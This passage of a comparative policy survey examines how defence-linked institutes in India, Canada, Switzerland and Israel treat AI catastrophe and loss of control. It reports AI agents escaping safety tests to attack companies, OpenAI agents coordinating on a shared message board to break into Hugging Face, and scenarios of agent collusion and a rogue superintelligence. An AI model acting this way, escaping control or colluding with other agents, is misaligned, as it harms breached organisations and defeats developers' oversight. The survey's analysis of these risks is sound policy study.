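On 15 October CERT-In warned of attacks by AI agents, some run by criminals and others that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). An Indian government agency was now describing AI systems that acted outside their developers' control as a present problem. It recommended better cyber security, because both kinds of agent had exploited old, well-known weaknesses. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that most of the targeted companies did not know that anyone had broken in. CERT-In's advice supports Pradhan's emphasis on basic repairs, but it does not address the next agent that escapes, which may be more skilled.

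In early November CERT-In finally obtained Mythos. IT ministry sources said the agency would proceed slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. CERT-In began with limited data in an isolated environment. This was a form of official assessment of one imported model, but its purpose was to find flaws in Indian software, not to decide whether India should admit the model.

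### Traces of the institutes' proposals

Joshi's remarks at the January launch show the most direct official interest in the proposals. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* quotes him as saying that India must "evaluate foundational models, standardize adoption, and build assurance systems". Evaluating models before adoption is the idea behind the assessment cards. But his board only advises, and he did not endorse a ban on imports.

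The government's later plans overlap with parts of the report. In July officials were considering a single command centre for AI threats, with legal authority from a new AI law and members from government, universities and AI companies. According to Aryan, they were considering it because they expected the time available to react to an AI-driven attack to shrink drastically within months. Such a centre could do the hour-by-hour monitoring that Waslekar wanted. However, officials planned to place it under the IT ministry, while he and Saran wanted the National Security Council to lead. The events of the spring explain the plan at least as well as the January report does.

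By November the IT ministry was preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation that would cover AI safety, deepfakes and a "human-first approach". Security assessments could fit under safety, but ministry sources said they preferred to let each sector's regulator go first, because strict general rules would affect everyone. The telecoms regulator had just proposed that phone companies adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious AI incidents. Such rules apply to companies that use AI in India, whereas Chadha was concerned with the few companies that might build AGI, and none of the leading ones is Indian.

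Military planners have different priorities. In *India's National Security Strategy*, published in Singapore in August 2026, Nachiappan describes AI as a source of national power that helps India watch its borders and deter China and Pakistan. The main AI danger he names is escalation. He does not discuss AI systems acting on their own, though he was writing two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

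## Canada and Switzerland: institutes that call for agreement between rivals

In 2026 a Canadian institute and the director of a Swiss one each published a text on AI catastrophe, and both recommended an agreement that includes the United States and China. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), in Waterloo, Ontario, reported on a scenario exercise it had run with the Canadian government. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), wrote an essay for a Hong Kong newspaper. Neither Canada nor Switzerland can make the two AI powers agree, and the texts differ on what smaller states should do given that limit.

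### CIGI's place at the edge of the category

CIGI is a governance institute and barely counts as defence-linked. Jim Balsillie, who made his fortune from the BlackBerry phone, founded it, and the federal and Ontario governments have supported it. Its clearest tie to defence is the readership of some of its work. An earlier special report, *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security*, summarised discussions about adopting AI in the armed forces. CIGI partnered on the scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

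The exercise came from CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, whose stated purpose is to advance international governance of AI. Its director, Duncan Cass-Beggs, used to lead strategic foresight at the OECD. Such a programme was likely to conclude that the world needs more international governance, so its reasoning deserves more attention than its conclusion.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might mean for national security by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

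CIGI sent out the scenarios beforehand, and the participants discussed them in small groups. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, led two of the groups. Participants could comment on a draft, but the report says it does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. It is a staff publication that drew on officials' opinions, and it does not commit the Canadian government to anything.

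Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five speeds), whether people can reliably control it (two degrees of control), and whether one, two or many developers are at the frontier. They chose five of the 30 possible combinations, most of them extreme, because they think governments neglect extreme cases.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Proposed response |
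|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more controllable | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
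| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make it serve everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

*Scenarios from Cass-Beggs and da Mota. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.*

The paper does not predict which scenario will happen. It says readers could replace 2030 with 2027 or 2035 without changing the logic, and elsewhere it warns that AGI might be only one or two years away. It argues that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plan.

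The 5% is an illustration. A small chance of catastrophe easily justifies an emergency exercise or a monitoring office, but it is a weaker argument for a worldwide prohibition, because a government that rates the danger at 5% may expect large benefits in the other 95% of cases. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the cost of acting now "relatively modest". That is probably true for Canada, which has no superintelligence project to give up, but American or Chinese leaders could see it differently.

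Two of the five scenarios assume that people can control a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this highly unlikely on such short timelines, but they include the scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is the best part of the design, because the case for an agreement then does not depend on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If control fails, the result may be extinction, but if it succeeds, the owners may fight each other or one of them may rule everyone else. Lord Markham used the prospect of a single winner to argue against a one-sided moratorium, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota count it as one of the dangers.

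### Decline and extinction in one list

The executive summary lists six dangers:

1. physical or cyber attacks by people who use AI maliciously;
2. relative economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly or inadequately;
3. the gradual displacement of people from decision making, where adoption goes too far;
4. global war, as competition between AI superpowers accelerates;
5. global tyranny, if one unconstrained actor controls AI;
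6. a threat to human existence, if people lose control to a rogue superintelligence.

A defence ministry would recognise most of the risks on the main list. The list omits dependence on foreign models, which is odd for a Canadian report. Participants worried about foreign interference through private AI companies and about middle powers being caught between rival blocs, but neither concern made the list.

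The paper treats competition as the link between slow AI adoption and human extinction. A country that adopts AI too slowly loses wealth and military strength to its rivals. If it adopts AI too quickly, it puts unreliable systems into its infrastructure, and people lose the skill and authority to overrule them. There may be a safe pace in between, but no country can keep to it while its rivals go faster. The same pressure pushes developers to cut corners on control. In the rogue scenario, some careful companies build safe systems, but less careful ones outcompete them.

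The paper treats the fear of falling behind as a reason for everyone to agree on limits, while other writers use it as a reason to speed up. It recommends that governments promote reliable AI and remove obstacles to its adoption, but it proposes international cooperation for all three of the superintelligence scenarios. It also tells security officials to stop seeing AI only as an enemy's tool, because with a rogue superintelligence "the AI is the enemy".

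The report sorts its policies into "no regrets" measures, such as wider adoption and better skills, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", such as the power to prevent superintelligence, which matter mainly in one. It urges governments to start on both. In practice, though, a busy ministry could carry out only the popular "no regrets" measures, cite the report in support and postpone the rest.

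### What the report asks governments to do

Cass-Beggs and da Mota address governments in general and offer no separate programme for Canada. They want limits on models that could help attackers cause mass casualties, and on the use of AI in decisions such as nuclear launch. They propose arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and checks within companies and states so that no single faction can seize control of a powerful system. They would also prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until the global risk is found tolerable through a "legitimate and qualified" process.

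Browne's commentary for RUSI contains a similar ban but does not specify who would lift it. CIGI had already proposed an answer in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Cass-Beggs and three co-authors published in 2024. The paper proposes a council to take political decisions, a scientific commission to advise the council, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory, and a way to settle disputes. These bodies could still be captured or deadlocked, but a government would at least know whom to ask to lift the ban.

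The 2026 report also argues for international control because courts and elections might not be able to restrain a faction that controlled both its country's armed forces and the most powerful AI. It suggests that the only reliable check may be other military powers, so even citizens of established democracies might be safer if rival states ran the system together and could retaliate against any member that tried to seize it. But an arrangement that relies on threats could also start a war if one member wrongly suspected another of cheating.

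Some of the advice covers what governments should do if prevention fails. They should be ready to isolate or destroy a data centre that houses a rogue system and, if necessary, to shut down the internet and much of the world's computing. They would need paper records and other backups to keep society running. Participants in this group considered setting off electromagnetic pulses worldwide to destroy electronics, and recognised that mass starvation would follow. One of them compared more modest preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams, since secure networks and stockpiles would be useful in other disasters too.

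In the short passage most relevant to middle powers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that if the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate for now, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Under the 2024 convention, a core group of states likewise adopted the rules first, with universal membership as the eventual aim.

### What the participants feared

The appendix on the day's discussion shows how hard it would be to move from such a discussion to a treaty with Beijing. In the group that imagined China as the only country with a superintelligence, some participants called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They named no benefits. Some thought Canada would be safer if the United States built one first, because it is an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that Canada should hope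 to stay on Washington's good side.

Several participants in the group that considered an American monopoly ranked nuclear war as the top risk, because a rival might strike before the United States got too far ahead. One person noticed that the worst scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence. The report's call for agreement follows from that observation, but many in the room still cared a great deal about which state came first.

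In a scenario for 2030, one group of participants raised "autonomous agent collusion" as a new way to attack systems and a possible route to loss of control. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents set up a shared message board and divided up the work of breaking into Hugging Face.

### Canadian defence scholars and parliamentarians

By August 2026, writers closer to the armed forces were citing the exercise. The Network for Strategic Analysis (RAS-NSA) is a group of Canadian defence scholars that began with funding from the Department of National Defence. Its policy paper (RAS-NSA, 2026) lists loss of control and catastrophic misuse among four risks of advanced AI, and cites the workshop's conclusion that governments must prepare now for the possibility of human-level or superhuman AI within five years.

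The paper also addresses the objection that Canada need not plan for AGI because it will not build it. RAS-NSA replies that this "has the logic backwards". CIGI's list supports the reply, since a pathogen designed with a foreign model, a war between superpowers or an escaped system could all reach Canada even if no Canadian company had built anything.

RAS-NSA holds that all four of its risks except loss of control could arise before AI surpasses human intelligence. That may be too reassuring. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a slower loss of control that doesn't require superintelligence, in which people hand over one decision after another until people no longer matter. In the July break-in, which was contained, agents also acted against their developers' wishes, well before AI had surpassed human intelligence.

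According to RAS-NSA, more than 30 MPs and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority. The same phrase appears in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which Canadian parliamentarians have signed. ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, asks Canada to negotiate an international ban on a "trust but verify" basis. According to a comparison of democracies in the online journal Just Security, the Canadian government instead aims to build trust while speeding up adoption, and mainly fears losing that trust and depending on foreign technology. This policy is closer to the advice that RUSI's guest authors gave Britain and Canada in February than to CIGI's.

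### A Swiss centre with Washington and Beijing on its council

GCSP has much stronger ties to the state than CIGI. Switzerland created it in 1995, and it became the country's practical contribution to NATO's Partnership for Peace, a programme for states outside the alliance. Its income in 2025 was about 16 million francs, according to GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Roughly a quarter of its funding comes from third parties, and Swiss public money provides most of the rest. According to FDFA's *The Geneva Centres* (2026), parliament approves the public funding every four years and the foreign ministry gives strategic guidance. The defence ministry has a seat on the foundation council. In *Address by Federal Councillor Martin Pfister at the anniversary celebration* (2025), Pfister, the defence minister, called GCSP and its two sister centres "vital instruments for Swiss foreign and security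 policy".

Like MP-IDSA, GCSP relies on its government for operating funding, but it mainly trains officials and officers and runs Track 2 talks. These are unofficial, confidential meetings in which experts and officials try out ideas that their governments are not ready to discuss openly. In 2025 the centre trained almost 2,000 people from more than 130 countries, and its mediation staff held 25 rounds of Track 2 talks. It also took part in a dialogue on cyber security between China and Europe in Beijing, and published options for a ceasefire in Ukraine that, it reports, policymakers are using.

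Fifty-five states sit on the centre's council, including the United States since 1996 and China since 2010. Both have also funded it in recent years. The centre therefore has good reason to look for common ground between them, and it would harm its own position by declaring either one the problem.

The institute's other work on AI is more conventional. In February 2026 it published *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026), which applies the experience of driverless cars to AI in weapons. It also advises the Swiss armed forces on defence innovation, in a project with Stanford University. Greminger's essay does not build on this work.

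### Greminger's argument

Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, starts from Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period". Greminger considers this dangerous. He quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and, like Chadha in India, interprets it. In his reading, people may lose control of autonomous systems, the most acute risks are in cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation, and AI could make military escalation and even nuclear war more likely.

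Greminger argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so rivals can cooperate out of self-preservation. They have done so before, on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. In the past two years states have also agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and an ocean conservation treaty. He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring the United States and China into talks, even without formal regulation.

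He proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and a collective response. He took the proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, which had published *India's AI Gambit* in January. GCSP co-hosted the launch of the group's new report on 6 July, and the group's president, Waslekar, is an old friend of Greminger's. The two had already worked together on the subject in France, where Greminger gave the keynote address (Greminger 2022, *Normandy Initiative on Global Security and Catastrophic Risk*). The Indian and Swiss texts are therefore not independent evidence that security institutes are reaching the same view.

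The compact is milder than the January proposals, in which Waslekar and colleagues wanted India to stop or regulate imports of "totally unacceptable" systems. The new report keeps the same four kinds of danger, including loss of control. According to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), an announcement by ICT4Peace, another co-host, the report replaces prohibition with tests before release, protection for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and reporting of serious incidents. The report finds that many governments are already adopting such measures separately.

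### Does agreement on misuse extend to loss of control?

The evidence for convergence is better for some dangers than for others. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that GCSP republished, sets out this evidence. In May the American treasury secretary announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. In June Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, mainly for cyber security. The article describes loss of control as the most debated of the four dangers.

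Keeping models from terrorists does not put either power at a disadvantage against the other. Preventing loss of control may require each to slow down its own laboratories and to believe that the other is doing the same. Progress on the first problem is welcome, but it is weak evidence that the two could agree on the second. Greminger's precedents are weak evidence for the same reason. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty mainly stops other countries from getting the bomb, and Washington and Moscow kept building theirs after they signed it. Shared alarm about climate change has not stopped emissions from rising. The ozone agreement is the best example, but industry had substitutes for the chemicals it gave up, whereas a state hoping to dominate with superintelligence has no substitute for it.

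Greminger also leaves out the Hugging Face break-in, which would have strengthened his argument. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the same day as two events he does cite, a call by Xi Jinping to prevent AI risks and a declaration by Nobel laureates in Rome. OpenAI admitted responsibility well before the essay appeared on 1 August, yet Greminger writes that AI has so far developed "under human oversight". ASPI's leaders centred their argument on the incident. Discussing it would also have exposed a weakness that the compact shares with ASPI's proposal, since a rule about release does not cover testing.

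### What is left for smaller states

The essay gives smaller states little to do. It praises the Netherlands and South Korea for their consultations on military AI, but otherwise focuses on the two superpowers and "influential stakeholders". In his opening remarks at the July launch, Greminger (2026, *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*) had also said that other states and civil society should see their own interest in more regulation, but he dropped that sentence from the essay.

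The Strategic Foresight Group has a fuller answer, which it calls "demand-side governance". Its paper *The Essential Convergence* (2026) notes that most AI rules apply to the companies that build models. But other countries can attach conditions to their large markets, public contracts, investment funds, technical standards and energy supplies. This approach suits Canada, with its electricity, and Switzerland, with its capital, better than Chadha's plan for an Indian-led task force suits India.

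It has two limits. Suppliers can also cut off buyers, as the American order on Anthropic's models showed in June. And buyers have most influence over what companies sell, so a company that expects to gain a decisive lead from a superintelligence inside its laboratory would have little reason to care about losing a contract in Zurich or Toronto.

CIGI's approach, a text that the powers could join later, has a precedent in the 1997 treaty against landmines. Canada led the negotiations, and Geneva hosts the treaty's secretariat. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign behind the treaty, was among the announced speakers at the July launch. The treaty did a great deal of good even though the United States and China never joined, because each country that gives up its mines spares its own people and its neighbours. But if one uncontrolled superintelligent system could harm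 everyone, an agreement on superintelligence would protect nobody until the countries able to build such a system signed it.

GCSP offers a place to meet, and traces its mission to the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The centre says the summit did not end the arms race but restored contact between adversaries. The host provided a neutral place once both leaders wanted to talk, but could not have persuaded them to want to.

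Both institutes also stand to benefit from the remedy they recommend. One promotes international governance and needs governments that want treaties, while the other arranges confidential talks and needs rivals who want to talk. This interest deserves the same suspicion as an arms manufacturer's donation to an institute that favours more weapons. It does not make the argument wrong, though, because a country that cannot win the race has more to gain from agreed rules than from trying to go faster.

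### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to carry out its plans, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Gianotti used to run CERN, the physics laboratory outside Geneva where scientists from rival countries have long worked together. The minister responsible, Albert Rösti, admits that the budget is rather small but expects the summit to succeed, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The government is also giving preparatory events a "Road to Geneva" label. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes one in Lausanne in September, which dealt with sovereignty, security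 and the governance of AI.

Rösti announced the dates on 6 July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in the same city and on the same day as Greminger's speech about extinction. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as the threats. He was speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which defends rights online, so the choice is not surprising. But his priorities for Switzerland's own summit were similar in spirit: access for developing countries, closer links between rules, science and practical uses, and governance that works in practice. In October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, visited New Delhi, called India a key partner for the summit and backed fair access to AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin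 Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Neither politician stressed loss of control, the danger that Greminger wants Washington and Beijing to face together.

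## Israel: INSS on military advantage and national capacity

Researchers at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv see the loss of Israel's advantage over its enemies as the most worrying AI danger, whereas Greminger asked rival powers to cooperate against a shared one. Israel has been at war for much of the time since October 2023. One INSS paper has "AI Abyss" in its title but is about rankings and a supercomputer. In 2026 INSS researchers added the concern that Washington could cut Israel off from the American models it relies on.

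### An institute of former officers and officials

INSS is based at Tel Aviv University. *National Technology Plan in Israel* (Sobelman and T.Z., 2024) describes the institute's mission as ensuring that the state is ready for any challenge to its national security.

INSS's clearest tie to defence is through its people. Tamir Hayman, its managing director in 2023, is a reserve major general who once headed military intelligence. Hadas Lorber, who wrote most of the 2026 INSS papers discussed here, has more than 25 years' experience in security, intelligence and international relations. She also leads a project on strengthening Israel's relations with the United States, which fits her papers' recommendation of closer cooperation with Washington.

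INSS tries to influence government policy directly. In 2019 it convened a team of experts to recommend an AI policy for Israel. Its topic page, *Advanced Technologies and National Security*, describes the institute as a pioneer in the field. The views in its publications are the authors' own.

### Antebi's memorandum

The team's work led to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, a memorandum Liran Antebi published in February 2021. She argues that Israel's economy and security could suffer if the government left AI to market forces while other states built national programmes. She also reports a concern that "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to follow, could destabilise international relations.

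Most of the 20 recommendations in the INSS memorandum are about building capacity. Antebi wanted a national strategy with a body to manage it, a multi-year programme like the one Israel already had for cyber security, computing infrastructure for the security services, and better software for processing Hebrew. Several recommendations concern safety. Until the technology had proved safe and reliable, she wanted the security services to give priority to AI that supports people over AI that replaces them. She also recommended that they adopt safety norms and an ethics code, that Israel decide which systems must keep human supervision, and that it join international efforts to keep AI from rogue actors.

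An INSS (2020) journal article from a year earlier treats the machines themselves as the danger. It warns that coding errors could cause autonomous systems to make wrong decisions and take unintended actions, and that an enemy could hack them. This is closer to loss of control than most of what followed, although the article is about faulty software, not a capable system that resists correction.

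### The 2023 conference

*Generative AI and National Security* (Noy-Freifeld, Antebi and Assraf, 2023) summarises a conference that INSS held on 30 July 2023, where the discussion was mostly about Israel falling behind in AI. Israel had slipped two places in an international AI index, while the United Arab Emirates was building its own language models. The army, including its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, lagged behind private companies in AI, though it had led the country in cyber security. Speakers blamed a lack of computing power, rigid structures and difficulty keeping skilled staff.

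They also warned that heavy reliance on AI could give an enemy new ways into the army's systems, and that deepfake videos could deepen divisions in Israeli society. In closing the conference, Hayman said that Israel's technological standing was declining just when Iran might acquire advanced capabilities, and that AI could disrupt the partly unmanned systems the army planned to use in combat.

The remedies were mainly government action and money: a national strategy, senior appointments, about two billion shekels to bring AI into government ministries, and a kind of "Manhattan Project" to recruit experts. Browne also referred to the first atomic bomb, but as a warning. Noy-Freifeld and colleagues report that the army was adopting AI with the necessary caution but also too slowly, and they do not say how much the caution contributed to the slowness.

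Ten weeks later Hamas attacked Israel, and the pressure for speed grew. Antebi (2024), in *טכנולוגיות מתקדמות* ("Advanced Technologies"), whose title continues "a lot, fast and not only military", drew lessons from Ukraine, where both sides were using AI and drones on a large scale. In November 2024 the state comptroller, who audits the government, complained that Israel had no long-term AI strategy (*The State Comptroller Published a Report on AI and Cyber*, 2024).

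### What the Nagel Committee recommended

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then gave the job to a committee under Jacob Nagel, a reserve brigadier general and professor. INSS's *The Nagel Commission Report* (2025) covers a different body, a commission on the defence budget that Nagel had just chaired.

The AI committee reported in August 2025. It had been asked to design an AI office for the prime minister, but it recommended spending 25 billion shekels over five years. According to CTech's *60,000 GPUs and global talent*, the proposals included 60,000 advanced processors, a national language model, tax incentives, looser privacy laws and possibly a civilian nuclear reactor to supply the electricity. The report included no cost-benefit analysis. The government adopted the report in September.

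The committee wanted Israel to be among the top five countries in the world in AI and called leadership in the field "an existential necessity". The existential danger it saw was Israel falling behind other countries, whereas for Browne and Cass-Beggs it is that somebody builds an AI nobody can control.

Ryan Gity, the committee's secretary, mentioned other risks in an article for The Jerusalem Post. He wrote that autonomous systems may behave unpredictably, that opaque models weaken control, and that hostile actors could use AI for cyber attacks or lethal weapons. He called for explainable models and ethical oversight, but the committee's recommendations, as he lists them, include neither. They cover computing, research, education, data and coordination. His most vivid example is a foreign recipe app that quietly adds 10% more sugar to one country's cakes to weaken its people. This is a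 fear of dependence, which a national model would address.

### A Hebrew language model

Two INSS researchers, Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin, responded to the committee in two papers. *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?*, published by INSS on 21 October 2025, addresses a question they thought the committee had neglected. The harm it describes is reliance on foreign models and the views built into them. Most training text is in English, so models tend to reflect an English-speaking outlook, and Chinese chatbots repeat the official line on the Tiananmen Square massacre or refuse to discuss it.

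Sobelman and Genkin's practical example is an assistant based on Google's Gemini for about 900 Israeli judges, registrars and their staff. Citizens' data may have to leave the country, and they estimate that processing costs at least 25% more than it would with a dedicated national model. They doubt that enough Hebrew text exists to train a large model from scratch and suggest adapting an open model, as the developers of DictaLM 2.0 did with about 50 billion Hebrew words.

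The proposal would keep data in Israel, but its treatment of bias is weak. Sobelman and Genkin object to a Chinese model that gives the state's version of history, yet they recommend an Israeli model partly because it would support Israel's "national narratives". They do not propose censorship, but they don't say who would choose the narratives.

They also wrote that AI systems were, at least for now, incapable of true rational thought or original ideas. Readers who accept that have little reason to worry about losing control of AI. Within six months, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose record of finding old software flaws is hard to reconcile with that view.

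### What the "abyss" is

The second paper, *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee—Rushing Toward the AI Abyss*, appeared on 5 November 2025. The "abyss", a word that appears only in the title, refers to wasted money. Sobelman and Genkin fear that Israel will spend heavily on status symbols that do little for its economy, citizens or security. The paper does not discuss loss of control or weak safeguards.

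A place in the rankings is one status symbol. The index in which the committee wanted a top-five place does not adjust for population or the size of the economy, so a small country will keep slipping unless it spends disproportionately for its size. Two other indices showed Israel improving in 2024, but Sobelman and Genkin traced this to a mistake: the compilers had counted a document of policy principles as an official national policy. A government could therefore rise in the rankings by publishing plans it never carries out, or improve people's lives, for example by opening up government data, without rising at all.

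The other status symbol is a state-owned supercomputer with 60,000 processors, which would take 18 of the 25 billion shekels. Sobelman and Genkin calculate that it would rank about 20th among the world's AI supercomputers in 2027. But the hardware cost of training models has been doubling every nine months. If the cost of staying 20th rose as fast, it would increase more than sixfold in two years. They expect the budget to be too small after 2028. Most of what the committee wanted AI to do for Israel also needs far less computing power, because running a trained model takes much less than training one.

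An INSS paper compares computing to electricity, which a country would not generate in one enormous power station. It says universities should run their own centre and get vouchers for more capacity, and the government should have a modest centre for sensitive data. For business, it says the state should encourage American technology companies to build data centres in Israel with local partners.

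The dispute is about means, since Sobelman and Genkin agree that AI could help preserve the military edge Israel depends on. They also acknowledge that INSS had itself recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. An American order in June 2026 exposed a gap in their alternative. They expected local staff to keep a data centre running if the foreign partner withdrew, but the order cut off foreign users' access to models, which a data centre in Israel would not have restored.

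Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that by August 2026 the new AI office had no itemised budget but was discussing buying up to 100,000 processors for about US$13.5 billion. Because of the cost, officials were thought willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 and encourage private companies to buy the rest, which is close to what Sobelman and Genkin had recommended. The government also planned to build its own supercomputer abroad because that would be faster.

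### INSS on frontier models in 2026

In 2026, INSS wrote about frontier models as something Israel might lose access to. Lorber (2026), in *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, published on 1 July, responded to the June order on Anthropic's models. The American government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government approved. Lorber notes that no federal law expressly covers such restrictions, and concludes that even a close ally can lose access through a decision it has no part in. She calls the new goal "access sovereignty", meaning reliable and continuous use of the best models.

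Pradhan's brief for MP-IDSA leaned towards Indian or open models, but Lorber thinks complete independence would be unrealistic and undesirable. She wants Israel to negotiate preferred status with Washington and the companies, as it already does in security matters, and to build domestic computing and specialised models as a fallback. She also wants a permanent body to track Israel's dependence. She mentions misuse in one sentence, as one of Washington's reasons for the restrictions, and does not discuss whether the models might escape their developers' control.

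Two more papers appeared after OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The Next Battle for Artificial Intelligence*, Lorber (2026) considered whether Israel should manufacture advanced chips, and warned that a factory could cost tens of billions of dollars and become a target, and that its output would not automatically go to Israel in an emergency. In August, Lorber and Ben-David (2026) explained in *The Token Economy* how the use of AI models drives demand for computing power.

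Web searches in English and Hebrew found no INSS text on loss of control. They paired the institute's name with "loss of control", "superintelligence", "existential risk", "frontier models" and "Mythos". A search of news from September 2026 also found nothing. These searches could have missed papers published after August, and they would not have found private advice to the government. The subject had reached Israeli readers by 10 September, when the daily newspaper Israel Hayom published *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (2026). Chadha's brief for MP-IDSA and the article by ASPI's leaders show that defence institutes can take up the subject, so INSS's apparent silence probably reflects its authors' wartime priorities more than any convention among such institutes.

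### Delay as a danger

No single INSS paper makes the full case for speed, but the parts form a coherent argument. Israel is small and cannot match its enemies in numbers, so it relies on better technology. *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), from Singapore's RSIS, likewise describes technological leadership as a pillar of Israeli security. This advantage shrinks if Israel waits while its enemies improve. Long wars also exhaust a small army. *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* (Greenberg, 2025) reports that officials hoped autonomous weapons would help Israel fight wars that need a lot of manpower.

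Lorber's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, published by INSS in March 2026, describes an American doctrine in which victory depends largely on how fast armed forces turn information into decisions. The press reported that commanders used Anthropic's model Claude during the American strikes on Iran to analyse intelligence, identify targets and simulate courses of action. Lorber concludes that Israel should stop developing separate AI tools and build AI into its chain of command, intelligence work and planning for operations on several fronts.

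She says AI in war raises hard questions of responsibility and oversight. She wants Israel to help write international standards, though its government has resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. She also reports that Anthropic considered AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and so refused the Pentagon's demand to remove all safeguards.

The argument has since been extended from armies to AI models. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's AI office, has said that the country must build its own AI to remain independent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. *Israel built the Iron Dome*, an opinion article in the same newspaper, warned that without money for a frontier model in the 2027 budget, Israel would have to ask permission to defend itself against the next cyber attack.

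### Faster decisions and more mistakes

Critics reply that speed takes away the time people need to catch errors. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that commanders may act on an AI recommendation because they cannot wait for detailed analysis, and that rivals will feel forced to speed up too. The foundation considers AI in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk.

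Suppose that one in 20 of a targeting system's recommendations is wrong and that an officer checks them over an eight-hour shift. With ten recommendations, the officer has 48 minutes for each and will meet a mistake about every other day. With 200, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each and will face ten mistakes a day. More of the errors will get through, even though the software is just as accurate. Lorber's evidence from Iran doesn't answer this objection, because the reports she cites describe how much time AI saved, and she gives no figures for wrong targets.

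The case for speed is strongest in missile defence, where a person who stops to think may be too late. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, which can wait a day. It also combines delays in procurement with delays in targeting. An army that takes five years to buy a useful system may lose its advantage, but an army can buy the system at once and still require an officer to spend an hour on each target. Antebi's 2021 memorandum allowed for this by recommending that Israel decide, system by system, where human supervision must remain. Lorber's paper has no such list, and a chain of command built around speed will make one harder to enforce.

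## Japan and South Korea: AI risk as a problem of military rules

Defence researchers in Tokyo and Seoul have studied the recent American and Israeli wars, and several worry that commanders now approve targets faster than they can check them. They propose rules to protect human judgement in war. Most also want their own armed forces to adopt AI sooner, and they write very little about general-purpose models that might act against the people who run them.

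### Four institutes and five texts

Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) is part of the defence ministry and calls itself the ministry's think tank (NIDS, 2026). It has about 90 researchers, some of them serving officers, and runs a ten-month strategy course for colonels and officials. In April 2026 it reorganised one department to cover space, cyber security and the military use of new technology. Its work also reaches policy directly, since the Ministry of Defense (2026) included analyses by NIDS researchers in this year's white paper.

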